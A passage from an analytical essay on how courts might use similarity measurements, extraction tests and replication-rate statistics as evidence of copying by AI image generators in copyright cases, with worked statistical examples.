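Counting matches can also miss similarity. In *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), a trial judge compared the choruses of two songs mostly note by note, found too few matches and ruled for the singer Mariah Carey. The Ninth Circuit reversed because comparing pitch sequences ignored how melody, rhythm and harmony worked together. The same objection applies to pixel distance, which compares each pixel separately.

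Experts sometimes contradict each other so much that the judge stops relying on them. In a 1941 dispute over "Someday My Prince Will Come", from Disney's *Snow White*, the judge relied instead on his "own musical sense, such as it is", as Charles Cronin recounts. The trial judge in *Altai* appointed his own expert, Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT. A judge facing two conflicting replication rates could do the same.

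In software cases, experts often use comparison programs to find matching code. Alex Aiken built Moss, one of the best-known, to catch students copying, and he warns users to inspect the matching passages instead of relying on the score. Reported rulings on such programs appear to be rare, perhaps because experts show the court the matching lines themselves. Courts have ruled on the next step, filtering out the parts of the software that copyright doesn't protect. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023), the Federal Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not done this.

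The AI lawsuits have added measurements of what models produce, such as the extraction test that Judge Chhabria relied on in *Kadrey*. In the lawsuits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A sample like this could show how often ordinary users receive copied text. No US court appears to have ruled on whether an SSCD score or a pixel distance is admissible as evidence of similarity.

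### Matching measurements to legal questions

Measurements help a court most when there are too many images for people to search, such as billions of training images or a year of Midjourney's output. A similarity score adds little when jurors can compare two pictures side by side.

For copying in fact, the most useful figure is how much more often copies reach a given score $s$ than independent works do:

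$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{score} \ge s \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{score} \ge s \mid \text{made independently})}$$

Suppose 60% of known copies score at least 0.7, but only 0.2% of independent pictures of the same subject do. A score of 0.7 or more then multiplies the odds of copying by 300. The independent pictures must show the same subject, and the expert must say how she found the match. If she searched 12 million images and the 0.2% rate applied to each, she should expect about 24,000 to score that high by chance.

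Pixel distance is the easiest measure to explain to a jury, and a very small distance is strong evidence of copying when the picture is detailed. It could also support a claim based on thin protection, which requires the works to be nearly identical. But jurors would usually see such a match for themselves. SSCD is better for searching because it can find a source that someone has cropped or recoloured.

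Scores for separate regions can show where the shared material is and how much of each picture it fills. That would help a judge decide whether the copying was *de minimis*, or whether the plaintiff's case rests on a plain background. Someone would still have to establish who created the shared material and whether copyright protects it.

Automated legal scorers such as CopyJudge come closest to measuring what a jury decides, which also makes them the riskiest to present to a jury. A party could use CopyJudge to choose which pairs of images its lawyers should review first. But an expert who presented its output as her own opinion would have trouble showing that the method is reliable, because it was often wrong in tests.

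The counterfactual methods, which estimate how a model would behave without the plaintiff's work, concern copying in fact. So do membership tests like Bohacek and Farid's, which check whether a picture was in the training set. Membership tests are most valuable when the developer won't say what it trained on, and they add nothing once the developer's own records list the picture. A counterfactual test could still help show whether the picture affected a particular output.

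A replication rate measured on real users' prompts is the best evidence of how often a service replicates training images in ordinary use. A court could consider this rate when assessing market harm, or when deciding whether users or the developer chose the copied material. To measure it, researchers would need a random sample of the prompts.

| Measurement | Legal question it can inform | Where it fails |
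|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Copying in fact, for near-duplicates; near-identity under thin protection | Misses shifted, redrawn and partial copies; gives unprotected areas equal weight |
| SSCD score | Copying in fact; which training image is the likely source | Misses many redrawn copies; no agreed threshold; no filtering |
| Region-level scores | How much the defendant took, and from which part | Can't show who created that part or whether copyright protects it |
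| Automated legal scorers | None directly; can sort pairs for human review | Poor filtering; doubtful labels; no access to facts outside the pictures |
| Counterfactual and training-set tests | Copying in fact | Don't measure similarity in protected expression; counterfactual tests can miss duplicated works |
| Rate over real user prompts | Market harm, responsibility for outputs, scale of remedies | Can't show that any particular picture infringes |

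None of these measures can replace the comparison of protected expression. After filtering out the unprotected elements, an expert could use the measures to find the relevant pictures and mark what they share. The judge or jury would then look at the pictures.

### Whether extraction is evidence of infringement

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and that researchers should design and report extraction tests around legal definitions. A count of memorized pictures would include a memorized image of a blank mannequin that shops use to display T-shirts, which is probably too generic to protect. The same count would miss a recognisable Mario in a pose that matches no known training image.

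Haviv and colleagues also object that many extraction tests depend on what the researcher already knows. In the London case, Getty obtained images with its watermark by using prompts that followed the structure of its own captions. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes skill and prior knowledge. They want researchers to report that knowledge and to ask whether each output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original.

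The first question is the legal one, and most replication studies don't address it. The second matters because thin protection covers only near-identical copies. The third, persistence, bears on remedies and on who is responsible, but not on whether a given copy is lawful, because a single copy can infringe even if no other prompt produces it. On the fourth, if the picture came from the plaintiff's work, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that a similar one might have arisen anyway.

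Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading of the Copyright Act's definition of a copy is a good reply to the broader argument that researchers who extract a photograph have confused a technical question with a legal one. On that reading, the extraction is evidence on the legal question of whether the weights are themselves a copy. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain copies in principle, but deny that existing extraction methods prove it.

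A rough count of information can settle some of this disagreement. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" has 15 characters, or about 75 bits at five bits each. Picking the best of 500 outputs adds at most 9 bits, since $\log_2 500 \approx 9$. Even a heavily compressed portrait of 10 kilobytes contains 80,000 bits. The researcher therefore supplied about a thousandth of the information in the portrait, and nearly all the rest must have come from the model. Some of the 80,000 bits describe what any portrait has in common, so the comparison overstates the plaintiff's case. The count would favour the plaintiff much less if the researcher had used a long, optimised prompt.

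Haviv and colleagues are right that extraction results need this kind of reporting. Their argument is a reason to limit what an expert says about extraction, but not to exclude the evidence when the plaintiff claims the model contains her work.

### Comparing whole bodies of work

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose to stop comparing single pictures. They test whether a model's output as a whole differs from a body of human work. They compare the pictures' CLIP embeddings with a function $k$, which gives a value near 1 for pictures that are close together and near 0 for pictures far apart. If $x$ and $x'$ are random human pictures and $y$ and $y'$ are random generated ones, the distance between the two groups is

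$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if the two groups follow the same distribution. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, the program mixes the pictures, divides them at random 500 times, and checks how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones.

Mukherjee and Chang compared human paintings in ten styles with pictures from Stable Diffusion. The test distinguished the two in every style using at most seven pictures from each source, although people in an earlier study could identify AI art only about 58% of the time. They repeated the test with 200 of Monet's water lily paintings and 200 imitations from each of five models, and the distance between the paintings and the imitations was larger for the newer models than for the oldest. They conclude that these models don't mainly regurgitate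 their training data. They also think the test suits *Daubert* because the random divisions give it a known false-alarm rate and it doesn't require access to the training data.

The test is almost blind to the copying that a plaintiff would sue over, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs are copies drawn at random from the human works and the rest are new. It follows from the formula that

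$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{with copies}} = (1-\varepsilon)^2\,\text{MMD}^2_{\text{without copies}}$$

If 1.2% of outputs are copies, the distance falls by about 2.4%. For the water lilies and Stable Diffusion, it would fall from 0.375 to 0.366, a change well within the margin of error. Mukherjee and Chang therefore recommend a separate search for individual copies.

The researchers' conclusion about regurgitation has a more basic problem. A program that only reproduced one Monet would have a very different distribution from the whole series, so the test would classify it as distinctive even though every output was a copy. The human paintings were also only a stand-in for the training set, which the researchers did not have. The false-alarm rate may be exactly as stated, but it applies to a question that is not part of an infringement claim. A judge could exclude the test for that reason under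 the first requirement of Rule 702.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the distance could guide remedies, with targeted damages for a model that only occasionally copies and broader orders for one whose output resembles its training data. But an injunction depends on how likely the model is to copy the plaintiff's work again, which this test can't estimate.

### An invented service with one million images

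Suppose a service makes one million images in a month. A detector compares them with the training set and flags 1.2%, or 12,000. Reviewers with legal training look at every flagged pair and find shared protected expression in a quarter of them, or 3,000. Those 3,000 images share protected expression with 400 different works.

The 12,000 images scored above the detector's threshold, which is a reason to examine them but not proof that they infringe. A plaintiff who told the court that 1.2% of the service's images were unlawful would be overstating the share by at least a factor of four.

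The figure of 3,000, or 0.3% of the month's output, is much better evidence of how often the service reproduces protected expression. It could help a court assess harm to the market or the developer's profits from copying. But not all 3,000 are necessarily infringements, because some pairs may not be substantially similar, some of the works may have only thin protection, and the developer may have licences or a fair use defence.

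The count of 400 works matters most for statutory damages. If all 400 qualified and their owners won, the awards would total between $300,000 and $12 million, or up to $60 million for wilful infringement. Each owner would still have to prove her own case. The images may also be unevenly spread across the works. One popular poster could account for 2,601 of them and the other 399 works for one each.

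Reviewers could save time by checking a random 1,000 of the 12,000 flagged pairs. If they found shared expression in 250, they could estimate the total at 3,000, give or take about 320. They could not produce the list of 400 works that way, because the sample would miss many works with only one copy.

The detector will also have missed some copies. Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 of the 988,000 unflagged images against the training set and find two more copies. That suggests the detector missed about 2,000 copies and found only 60% of the total. With just two examples, the number missed could plausibly be from about 240 to 7,100. An expert who reported only the flagged images would leave out the largest uncertainty in her estimate.

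A very low replication rate can still mean a lot of copying. If a service cut its share of copies from 0.3% to 0.001% while growing from one million to one billion images a month, the number of copies would rise from 3,000 to 10,000 a month.

### When a search finds no copies

A developer may tell the court that its expert checked a large sample and found nothing. If the true rate of copying is $p$, the chance of finding no copies in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

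$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Mukherjee and Chang searched 2,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion for individual copies and flagged none. By the statistical rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or about one picture in 830. That limit applies only to copies of the 2,500 human paintings in their comparison set, and only to copies close enough for their program to flag.

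If the detector finds only 60% of copies, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $5/n$. The limit also assumes that the outputs are independent. Suppose an expert generates 500 pictures from each of 20 captions and finds no copies among the 10,000 pictures. Because she tested only 20 captions, up to 15% of similar captions could plausibly still produce copies reliably.

Even if nobody found a copy in the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the rate could still be about one in 6.7 million, or 150 copies a day on a service that answers a billion prompts a day. A photographer worried about one picture would learn more from a small test using its caption. If she generated 3,000 images from the caption and none was a copy, she could conclude that the caption produces a copy less than about 0.1% of the time.
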